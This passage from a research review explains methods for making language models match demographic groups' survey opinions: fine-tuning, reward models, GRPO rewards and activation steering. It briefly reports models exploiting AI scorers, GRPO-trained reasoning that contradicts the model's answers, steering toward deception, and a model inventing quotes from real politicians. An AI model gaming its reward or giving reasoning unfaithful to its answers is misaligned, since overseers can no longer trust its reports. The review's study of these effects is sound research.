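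The gains were also more even than in Zhao and colleagues' study. For each of the 22 groups in the training data, training closed 38% to 54% of the gap between the prompted model and a fresh sample of real people, and it helped Republicans slightly more than Democrats. Suh and colleagues attribute the evenness to using equal amounts of data for each group, but Zhao and colleagues also did that within each category. It may matter more that Suh and colleagues trained a single model for all groups and measured the whole spread of answers, so an improvement could show up even when the model's top answer didn't change.

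Small religious groups remained the hardest to match after training. Llama 3 70B's answers were still 0.157 away from those of Hindus and 0.144 away from those of Muslims. Each group makes up less than 1% of respondents. Some of this distance reflects uncertainty in the survey, since a new sample of Hindu respondents would differ from the original by about 0.08.

SubPOP's loss also treats each question separately, so it doesn't reward a model for learning which opinions go together. Williams and colleagues found the same weakness in OpinionGPT. A model that predicts a group's multiple-choice answers well may also still not express the group's views in conversation. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) moves closer to conversation by using questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, which people answer in their own words, so there is no fixed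 list of options to assign probabilities to.

### Who supplies the judgments

Few developers train an assistant on a representative survey. Developers usually rely on paid raters, who choose between replies. Often, the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a reward model, but it still depends on who chose between the replies.

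*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the answer options in OpinionQA, then converted the scores into percentages. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But the models had similar rankings of which groups they matched better and worse, with an average correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and were worse at matching some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

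That differs from the liberal, well-educated and wealthy profile that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's feedback-tuned models, so a developer can't assume that human feedback always shifts a model in the same direction.

Elle also tested the reward models for stereotypes. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim are seen running from a bombing, and the question is which of them planted the bomb. Without further information, the right response is that nobody can tell. One reward model, Beaver, never preferred that kind of response on any question in the test, while two others tended to prefer it even when the text gave the answer. UltraRM did well on this test, but in another it consistently scored stereotyped sentences above ones that contradicted the stereotype.

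Naming a group in the prompt didn't reliably bring the reward models closer to that group, and it made two of them more likely to favor stereotyped text. A developer who used such a model to train an assistant for a particular group could be rewarding stereotypes of that group. Elle did not train any assistants with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much of the bias would carry over. Most of the data dates from 2024.

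In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

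Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. These effects are small, perhaps partly because people within each group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

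How the researchers handled disagreement between raters made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. At least two people rated each reply, and they disagreed on about 85% of them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. Using the majority rating reduced it by 0.158, and keeping only replies whose raters all agreed reduced it by 0.039.

Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples, which could explain part of its advantage. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, at 0.229, even though it leaves only one rating per reply, as a majority vote does. The majority vote apparently loses useful information about how strongly people object. Reducing the five-point scale to yes or no also weakened the effect, to 0.198. DPO did much better than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

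The differences between groups are harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' idea of emotional awareness may differ from each group's. Black participants rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups evidently applied different standards. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to that of White participants, models trained on their ratings would score higher for that reason alone. It would be fairer to have members of each group rate the trained models and check whether they prefer the one trained on their own group's ratings.

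## Rewarding reasoning that ends in the group's answers

Training on written replies gives a model someone else's reasons along with the group's answers. Another approach lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards it whenever the final answer is right. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for math and programming, where a program can check the answer. For group alignment, the program checks the model's answer against the group's survey answers.

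### How the training works

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it comes from DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. The "group" in its name is a set of responses to one question, not a demographic group. One training step goes like this:

1. The model receives a question and usually a demographic group, such as how a Baptist would answer whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die.
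2. It writes several responses, often 8 or 16, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
3. A program gives each response a reward, r, such as 1 if the answer matches the survey and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The program turns each reward into an advantage, (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
5. Training makes every word of the responses with positive advantages more likely, and every word of those with negative advantages less likely. A cap on the size of each change, and often a penalty for moving away from the original model, keep the training stable.

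If two of eight responses match the survey, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two matching responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Older algorithms train a second model to estimate how good a response is. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) notes that GRPO saves memory and computation by comparing the responses with each other instead. But *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a question if all the responses to it get the same reward.

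None of these steps scores the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a well-known use of the method, rewarded only correct final answers and a required format. Its developers chose not to have another AI model score the reasoning because models learn to exploit such scorers.

Suppose most Baptists in the survey answered no when asked about assisted dying. Three responses that also answer no get the same reward, even if one says that only God should end a life, another cites the risk that hospitals would pressure poor patients, and the third argues in favor of assisted dying.

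### When rewarding answers also improves reasoning

In math, rewarding answers can improve reasoning indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a condition for this. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the probability that flawed reasoning does, and c the share of the model's reasoning that is sound. The average reward is then cα + (1 − c)β, and sound reasoning beats that average by

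(1 − c)(α − β).

So GRPO favors sound reasoning on average as long as α is greater than β.

In math the gap between α and β is usually large. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. But in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), people checked 100 problems that a small GRPO-trained model had answered correctly and judged the reasoning spurious in 32% of them.

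For group alignment, "sound" reasoning would have to mean reasoning that members of the group actually use. Survey questions have only a few options, so almost any argument has a fair chance of ending in the right one. Reasons the group doesn't hold can also lead to its answer as reliably as reasons it does. If Baptists oppose assisted dying only on religious grounds, a model that always cites pressure from hospitals would still always answer no. Then α and β are both 1, the gap is zero, and training with GRPO doesn't favor either argument over the other.

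### Better answers and less readable reasoning

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) applied the method to OpinionQA. The prompt named one demographic attribute and told the model to reason step by step from the perspective of a person with that attribute. The reward was 1 if the final answer was the group's majority answer and 0 otherwise. The test questions did not appear in the training data.

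The researchers also checked whether the reasoning supported the answer. They showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the question and the chain of thought, but not the group or the answer, and asked which option the reasoning favored. The table shows how often Claude's choice matched the model's answer, for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Model gives the group's majority answer | Claude recovers the model's answer from its reasoning |
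|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 67.7% | (no reasoning) |
| Fine-tuning on explanations by GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.8% | 94.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.3% | 70.3% |

Reinforcement learning produced the most accurate answers and needed only 25–30% of the training data to match the other methods. The trained model also beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model without this training, which scored 66.3%. For a second small model, Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on answers by only 0.8 points. Because the target was the majority answer, a model with a perfect score would still exaggerate group differences, as described earlier.

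Meanwhile, Llama's reasoning became a worse guide to its answers. The drop from 79.1% to 70.3% is too large to be chance with 1,000 examples per method. Fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations produced the most readable reasoning, but that reasoning isn't evidence of a group's perspective either, because whenever GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked it to justify that answer.

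Zhang and colleagues suggest a benign explanation for the drop. Training may encourage the model to consider several points of view, which would make its own position harder to identify. Their evidence comes from another dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, where the model decides whether a value such as autonomy supports a given action, opposes it or could do either. When Claude failed to recover the model's answer, it chose "either" 58.6% of the time, though that was the correct answer to only 15.9% of the questions. The researchers also read 20 of these chains of thought and found phrases such as "on the other hand" in every one.

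This evidence is weak because the match between reasoning and answers didn't fall on Value Kaleidoscope, where it was 77.1% before training and 77.3% after. It fell on OpinionQA, where the researchers didn't do this analysis. They also don't report how often the model hedged before training, or how often it hedged when Claude did recover its answer.

One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the explanation well. The model was asked whether autonomy supports diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. It wrote that this person had not consented, concluded that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations", and then answered "oppose". That was the correct option, so the response would have earned the full reward in training. The reasoning is hedged, but its conclusion also contradicts the answer.

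A simpler explanation is that the reward never required the reasoning and the answer to agree. Two studies of other tasks support this. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found that models that process both images and text contradicted their reasoning more often after GRPO training. *OS-Oracle* (2025) reports that a model trained to judge actions on a computer screen sometimes gave reasons why an action was correct and then labeled it as wrong.

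The effect isn't universal, though. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that in 14-billion-parameter models, GRPO produced reasoning that supported its conclusions better than direct preference optimization did. But GRPO's rewards also depended on the response's structure. And comparing it with another training method doesn't show whether GRPO made the reasoning better or worse than it was before training.

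Both explanations could be partly right. To find out, researchers could take the OpinionQA responses where Claude chose the wrong option, before and after training, and count how many leave the conclusion open and how many contradict the answer.

In other cases, the reasoning doesn't determine the answer. In one OpinionQA example, the trained model answered as a conservative that the government should provide less assistance to people in need. Its reasoning supported a safety net for those in genuine need, along with personal responsibility and a limited role for government. A reader could reasonably conclude from this that the person thinks the current amount of assistance is about right. The model may have learned which option conservatives choose without learning an argument that leads to it.

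### One model per person or party

*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 US survey respondents. The prompt mentioned only the person's or party's country, so the model had to learn everything else from their answers to other questions.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on arguments paired with the person's or party's real answers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the arguments for the Swiss candidates and US respondents. The GRPO reward then gave one point for the right answer and up to one point for the required format, with a small penalty for reasoning longer or shorter than a set length. The reward therefore did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

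The table shows F1 scores after fine-tuning alone and after adding GRPO. The scores are calculated for each answer option and then averaged, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Random guessing would score 50 for the Swiss candidates, who could only answer yes or no, and 33 for the others, who could also answer neutral.

| Base model | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
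|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 66.9 | 49.0 → 52.5 | 42.8 → 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 49.4 | 35.1 → 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B | 67.6 → 70.7 | 51.9 → 53.2 | 39.2 → 45.4 |

GRPO improved eight of the nine scores and lowered one, for Llama on the US respondents. Some of the gains are uncertain, and the smallest, for Magistral on the German parties, could easily be chance. Each Swiss candidate and US respondent had only 12 test questions. The researchers also measured variation by sampling answers repeatedly from the same trained model, which leaves out the randomness of training. GRPO depended on the fine-tuning before it. Without it, Llama scored 55.1 on the Swiss candidates, lower than with fine-tuning alone.

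In the Swiss data, the trained models still predicted left-wing candidates clearly better than centrist and right-wing ones. To test whether a left-leaning base model caused this, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every candidate's answers and trained again. The models then predicted the originally left-wing candidates worse and the originally right-wing ones better, but they still predicted the right-wing candidates less well than they had predicted the left-wing ones before the reversal. The political direction of the answers therefore can't fully explain the gap.

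Neutral answers were part of the problem for the US respondents. The models predicted these answers worst, and right-wing respondents gave them most often. Removing them improved the scores for everyone, but a gap between left and right remained.

On a map of Swiss politics, the models of both left-wing and right-wing candidates were closer to the center than the candidates themselves. Random errors would have a similar effect, but whatever the cause, the simulated candidates differ from each other less than the real ones do.

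The political leaning of the arguments used in fine-tuning also affected the models' predictions, so it matters even to a developer who only cares about answers. Models fine-tuned on only progressive arguments got worse at predicting right-wing candidates but not consistently better at predicting left-wing ones. Conservative arguments hurt predictions for left-wing candidates in the same way, though less severely.

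A model's answer may reverse with little change in its reasoning. In one example, Llama was asked whether unequal chances in life are "not really that big a problem". Before training, it disagreed on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal shot at success. After training on a right-wing respondent's answers, it agreed, on the grounds that some inequality is inevitable and gives people an incentive to work hard, but added that everyone should still have "opportunities to improve themselves". The researchers point out that its reasoning still appealed to equal opportunity. The survey didn't ask this respondent for reasons, so nobody can tell whether either argument is theirs.

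Berdoz and colleagues say the reasoning was usually coherent and consistent with the answer, but they also give examples of failures. A model of a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because they might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, which is an unlikely argument in a Swiss energy debate. Another model began by supporting same-sex marriage, then moved on to street prostitution. Either response would have received the full reward if its final answer was right.

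### Adding a reward for the spread of answers

A reward for accuracy favors the majority answer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, tried to counteract this with a bonus for answers the model gives too rarely. Earlier that year, *ACE-Align* (2026) had used a similar reward as a baseline for another method.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to simulate individual respondents from OpinionQA. The prompt listed up to 12 attributes of a respondent, including age, religion and party, and the model wrote eight responses. For a question whose options have no natural order, the reward for a response with answer y was

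R = [p(y) − f(y)] + a + 0.1s.

Here p(y) is the share of a demographic group that gave the answer y, and f(y) is how often the model has recently given it when simulating members of that group. The accuracy reward, a, is 1 if y is this respondent's real answer, 0 if it is a different answer and −0.5 if the program can't read the model's answer. The format reward, s, is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise.

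Suppose 40% of a group say "no", but the model has been answering "no" for only 10% of its simulated members. Each "no" then gets a bonus of 0.3 and each "yes" a penalty of 0.3. If the options form a scale, the method compares cumulative shares instead, so the bonus reflects whether the model's answers lean too far toward one end.

The model processes only 16 respondents at a time, and they rarely share a question, so one batch gives little information about how it answers for a whole group. The method therefore keeps a running average for each question and group, weighting the old value at 80% and the new answers at 20%. Each respondent belongs to many groups, such as women, Baptists and people over 65. The method updates the averages for all of them, then picks one group at random to calculate the bonus. It doesn't use combinations such as Baptist women over 65, because they contain too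 few people.

### Two measures that can disagree

The researchers measured the match with each group's answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the group's distribution, f is the model's and m is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(f, m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no answers in common.

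They also used distinctive profile correlation, which measures whether the model gets the differences between groups right. For each question, group and answer option, they subtracted the share of all respondents who chose the option from the share of the group who did. If 52% of Democrats and 33% of all respondents choose an option, the difference is +19 points. They did the same for the model's answers and then calculated the correlation between the real and simulated differences. A score of 1 means the simulated differences are exactly proportional to the real ones, and 0 means they are unrelated.

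These are the results for new respondents on questions from the training data:

| Method | Accuracy | Divergence (lower is better) | Profile correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same survey-wide percentages for everyone | 46.4% | 0.0071 | −0.001 |
| Prompt only | 39.9% | 0.1688 | 0.218 |
| Fine-tuning on group percentages | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.077 |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.301 |
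| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.329 |

The method in the first row uses no demographic information. It has the best divergence in the table, but its correlation is almost zero. *Population Fidelity* found with a similar baseline that a model can look accurate on divergence without any information about any group.

Fine-tuning on group percentages looks almost as uninformed, although Suh and colleagues found that such training taught a model how groups differ. The comparison may be unfair to their method, in which the prompt named only the group whose percentages the model had to match. In the new version, the prompt listed all of a person's attributes, but the target came from one of their groups, chosen at random. The model couldn't know which one, so the best it could do was average over all of them, which blurs the differences. Ma and colleagues caution that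 the two versions of reinforcement learning are the only closely matched methods in the table.

In that comparison, the bonus reduced the divergence by 34.5% without lowering accuracy. On questions that weren't in the training data, it reduced the divergence by 14.6%, from 0.1030 to 0.0879, while accuracy was almost the same (53.1% with the bonus and 53.5% without). The researchers repeated the training three times, and each time the bonus improved both the divergence and the correlation.

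The correlation improved unevenly. In a breakdown of one of the three runs, the divergence fell for every group, but the correlation on new questions got worse for all four age groups. It fell by 0.11 for people over 65 and by 0.20 for widowed people, two groups whose views were also poorly represented by the models in Santurkar and colleagues' study.

The paper's most striking example is a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Among real respondents, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans answered "a great deal". The model trained only for accuracy got the direction wrong, with 46% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans. With the bonus, the figures were 51% and 25%, so the direction was right but the gap was too small. The test data for this question included only 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans, and the researchers selected it for a case study, so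 it illustrates the method at its best.

All these results come from one small model and one US survey panel. The method doesn't try to match which opinions go together or train the model on a group's reasons. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had Qwen write reasoning for 60,000 training examples. They kept one response for each example where Qwen reached the respondent's real answer, which left 33,045. The model therefore started from its own explanations of other people's answers, and the later reward checked only whether the reasoning was present, not its content.

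### The remaining pull toward the majority

The bonus and the accuracy reward work against each other. A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where they balance. Take the group in which 60% say yes and 40% say no, treat the two options as unordered, and assume that the model knows only the group. Let x be the share of the time that the model says yes. The average rewards, leaving out the format reward, are:

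- for yes, 0.6 for accuracy plus a bonus of 0.6 − x, or 1.2 − x in total
- for no, 0.4 for accuracy plus a bonus of 0.4 − (1 − x), or x − 0.2 in total

These are equal when x is 0.7. At the correct share of 60% yes, another yes still earns more than another no, so training raises the yes share until the split is 70/30. For a group with a 40/60 split, training lowers the yes share until the split is 30/70. The real difference between the groups is 20 points, but the simulated difference is 40.

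By the same calculation, if at least 75% of a group agree, the model would end up always giving their answer. For the 60/40 group, halving the weight on accuracy would bring the model's answers to 65/35, and removing the accuracy reward would bring them to 60/40. If the program treated yes and no as ordered, the bonus would be weaker and the model's answers would settle at 80/20.

Neither of the two measures would reveal the problem:

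| How the model answers | Difference between the groups | Divergence | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes half the time for both groups | 0 points | 0.005 | about 0 |
| Matches the real shares | 20 points | 0 | 1 |
| Stops at the balance point (70/30 and 30/70) | 40 points | 0.006 | 1 |
| Always gives the majority answer | 100 points | 0.164 | 1 |

A correlation doesn't change if every simulated difference doubles, so distinctive profile correlation captures the direction of group differences but not their size. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. The measure therefore can't detect exaggeration, and in this example it gives a perfect score to a model that always gives the majority answer. The divergence penalizes that model, but it scores doubling the difference about the same as ignoring it. Dividing the average size of the simulated differences by the average size of the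 real ones would check for exaggeration directly. In the gun example, the gap between the parties was 26 points in the simulation and 39 in reality, a ratio of 0.67, so the model understated the difference.

The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which could make the pull stronger. If a question has two options and all eight responses are correctly formatted, their rewards take only two values. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the effect of the gap's size, so only which answer earned more matters. In the example, once the model says yes at least 60% of the time, the bonus is never large enough to change which answer earns more. It would therefore have no effect, and the model would drift toward always saying yes.

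*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with yes/no logic questions, where adding a bonus for consistent answers produced a reward that in effect depended only on correctness. With three or more options, the size of the bonus still matters.

### Rewarding only the spread

A developer who wants a model to stand in for a population can drop the accuracy reward. But it doesn't work to compare the model's whole set of responses with the target percentages and give every response the same score. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Sample What You Say* that GRPO subtracts the average reward, so if all the responses have the same score, every advantage is zero.

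Their solution is to score each answer by how rare it is among the other responses. If q(y) is the target share for answer y, and h(y) is the share of the other responses that gave it, the reward is

2[q(y) − h(y)].

Suppose the target is 60% "yes" and 50 of 64 responses say "yes". Each of the 14 "no" responses gets a reward of 2(0.4 − 0.206) = 0.39, because 13 of the other 63 responses (20.6%) also say "no". Each "yes" response gets −0.36. Training therefore makes "no" more likely until the shares are close to the target. The method also does not divide by the standard deviation.

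Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on draws from urns and on opinion questions from several countries, usually with the target percentages in the prompt. They measured the mismatch as Meister and colleagues did, but subtracted the error that even a perfect sampler would have by chance. Training removed 80–92% of the remaining error on new prompts of these two kinds, and 61–72% on Meister and colleagues' book preferences, which were not in the training data. When the prompt left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country, training removed 56–69%.

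The training lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.1 points. In a separate experiment with mathematical distributions, fine-tuning on the target percentages fit the training examples better than the new reward did. But fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score by about 10 points, while the new reward barely changed it.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can narrow the gap between stating what percentage of a group gives each answer and answering as its members would. It is weaker evidence that the method teaches a model what a group thinks, because the prompt usually supplied that information. Responses were also limited to 24 tokens, so the training involved no reasoning.

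### Giving the reasoning its own target

Developers can also reward properties of the reasoning. *OS-Oracle* added a reward for verdicts that agree with the stated reasons. The same change would probably make Zhang and colleagues' model easier to read, but a model's reasons can agree with its answers even if nobody in the group holds those reasons.

To train a model on a group's reasons, a developer needs some record of them. *HumanLM* (2026) tries to infer one from what people write. It trains the model to match a person's underlying state, such as disagreement, rather than their exact words. The paper argues that the wording can vary while the state stays the same, since someone who disagrees might say "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. This brings the training closer to what a person thinks, but the state is still inferred from their text.

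*MIMESIS* (2026) uses more direct evidence to simulate users of AI assistants. According to the paper, people's messages alone give a model no target for the reasoning that comes before them, so it adds a dataset in which users explain why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's responses. People's explanations of their own behavior can be wrong, and this simulator isn't built to represent demographic groups. But a developer who had explanations from several members of each group, as proposed earlier, could use them as a training target in the same way.

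## Adjusting the model's internal activations

In activation steering, the developer changes the numbers the model computes while it is producing an answer. Unlike prompting, this doesn't change the model's input, and unlike training, it doesn't change the model permanently. Outside researchers can use activation steering only on open models such as Llama.

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per fragment. To steer it toward a group, a developer would do the following:

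1. Write two sets of texts, A and B, that differ in perspective, such as the same questions put to a Baptist and to a non-religious person.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations, h, at one layer, usually at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the averages to get a steering vector: v = average of h over A − average of h over B.
4. While the model answers a new question, add a multiple of the vector at the same layer: h′ = h + αv.

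A positive α pushes the model toward A, a negative one pushes it toward B, and a larger number pushes harder.

Suppose a model represents each word with only two numbers, called activations, the first higher for religious text and the second higher for old-fashioned text. The Baptist texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). The other texts have (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). If a new question has activations (2, 2) and α is 0.5, steering adds half the vector to get (3.5, 2.5). The answer becomes more religious, as intended, but also more old-fashioned, because the Baptist texts happened to be more old-fashioned than the others.

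Steering changes activations that affect everything the model computes afterwards, including its chain of thought, so it seems to be the most direct way to influence the model's reasoning. However, a changed representation doesn't prove that the model reasons as the group does. A vector might only make "no" a more likely answer to questions about assisted dying, without making the model use any of the reasons a Baptist might have for that answer.

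This is a particular risk when the change is made close to the answer. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) steered a model at the last word of the prompt while it rated words on scales such as good–bad. Because that position directly produces the answer, they studied each vector's effects only on scales other than its own.

### Steering politics, culture and character

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political ideology inside three 7-billion-parameter models. They prompted each model to write a statement as each of 552 US politicians and recorded its activations. They then fitted linear formulas that use the activations to predict how each politician's voting record scores on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The best formulas' predictions correlated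 at about 0.85 with the real scores. Without refitting, the formulas also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets (correlations of 0.72 to 0.80), so they had captured something more general than individual politicians' records.

The researchers then used the formulas' coefficients as steering vectors while the models wrote about nine political issues. The correlation between the strength of steering and how conservative the text sounded was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and the text became incoherent when the steering was too strong.

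The vectors came from the models' imitations of politicians, who aren't typical of the people who vote for them. Kim and colleagues also measured how conservative the text sounded, which is different from how closely it matched the opinions of conservative Americans.

Cultural knowledge may be easier to steer. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answers correctly if the question mentions Japan. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on English prompts that named the user's country than on local-language prompts that didn't. But naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and, according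 to an AI judge, more stereotyped.

Steering avoided this trade-off. The researchers built vectors for Gemma 2 9B from pairs of prompts, such as the same question with and without the country named. The vectors made answers more local even when the prompt didn't mention the country, and the stories stayed varied and were less stereotyped. A vector built from questions about people's names also worked on questions about cities.

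There was also preliminary evidence for a universal vector that moves the model toward whichever culture goes with the prompt's language. Such a vector can't contain facts about Turkey or Bangladesh, so it presumably makes the model use information it already contains. That is encouraging, given how little Robbani's model used its information about groups. But a method that works for questions with a right answer, such as one about a common Turkish name, may not work for questions about assisted dying, on which members of a group disagree.

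Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviors. They built each vector from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the intended behavior, from 0 to 100. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Intended behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
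| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a religious person | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a general tendency but is poor at supplying the knowledge that a specific identity requires. Demographic groups are most like the archetypes, for which prompting worked much better than steering. The scores also don't measure accuracy, since a caricature of a religious person would score high for showing the intended behavior very strongly.

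Steering also made the answers worse. Their relevance to the question averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. Some of this loss may come from steering too strongly, since the experiments included strengths at which the text became incoherent. It is also hard to predict which vectors will work. Across the 50 behaviors, the distance between the two sets of examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.045).

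### What a vector inherits from its texts

A steering vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, including any the developer didn't want. In the toy example, the unwanted difference was an old-fashioned style. With real texts, it could be dialect or the habits of a profession, for example.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When steered toward the Democrats, the model continued the phrase "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When steered toward the Republicans, it wrote that the program would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a Republican congressman, Mo Brooks. Tam could find no source for this quotation or for similar ones attributed to other real people. A Republican voter asked about health care probably wouldn't answer with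 a congressman's press quote. The model may have done so because the direction came from politicians' tweets, but it also invented a newspaper byline after Tam had removed the direction, so the direction can't be the only cause.

The problem is clearest for gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses a gender vector to test models for discrimination. In one test, a model predicts whether loan applicants are good credit risks. The researchers remove explicit signs of gender from an application, then move the model's activations toward "female" or "male" and check whether the prediction changes. They run similar tests for court cases, college admissions and medical diagnoses. The models' predictions often depended substantially on gender or another protected attribute, even where changing the words in the text had revealed little bias.

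The vector deliberately includes stereotypes. The texts used to build it express gender directly, through words such as pronouns, and indirectly, through stereotyped traits and occupations. This makes sense in an audit, because a model can discriminate against women by inferring gender from an applicant's job.

The same vector would be a harmful way to represent women's views. The researchers introduced the extraction method a year earlier in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025), using sentences that ChatGPT wrote from lists of gender-coded words. The model guesses the gender in each sentence, and its more confident guesses are weighted more heavily. The vector represents what the model associates with women and isn't based on any woman's opinions. A developer who used it to personalize an assistant for women would be applying the stereotypes that the audit is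 meant to detect.

Vectors meant for simulating survey respondents can have a similar flaw. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, built theirs from the answers models gave to survey questions while playing characters. They had GPT-4o write the characters and told it to give each one the "typical attitudes" of its demographic category. The vectors therefore start from GPT-4o's descriptions of what is typical.

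A better method would be to build the vectors from answers that real members of the group and other people gave to the same questions. A developer would still have to match the two sets of people on other attributes. Otherwise, a vector for Baptists might partly be a vector for older people or Southerners.

### Removing a direction to reduce bias

Developers can also use a vector to remove information. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the gender vector. In the toy example, the part of (2, 2) along (3, 1) is (2.4, 0.8), and subtracting it leaves (−0.4, 1.2).

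The bias score is how far a model's guesses about the gender in a sentence lean toward female or male, where 0 means no lean. Removing the gender direction reduced the score from 0.65 to 0.02 for Mistral Nemo 12B, from 0.65 to 0.32 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.37 for OLMo 2 7B. Subtracting averages, a simpler method, only reduced Llama's score to 0.60 and tended to correct some sentences too much and others too little.

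A score near 0 isn't necessarily good. The researchers replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the sentences. Many of the other sentences still state the gender, so a model that favors neither gender on them has lost information it should have. This matters for group alignment because removing a group's direction could erase true group differences along with the stereotypes.

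*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a steering vector built from 7,000 sentence pairs to reduce bias against the dialect. The researchers tested six steering strengths to study the trade-off between reducing bias and preserving the model's language ability, then chose one.

### Tests against real respondents

Two studies from 2026 compare steered models with real people's answers. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 respondents from the World Values Survey on 259 questions. Their full method combines demographic vectors with a persona prompt, a randomly chosen language and random noise, which is meant to make members of the same group differ from each other. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers, where lower is better:

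| Model | Persona prompt | Simple demographic vectors | Full method without noise | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
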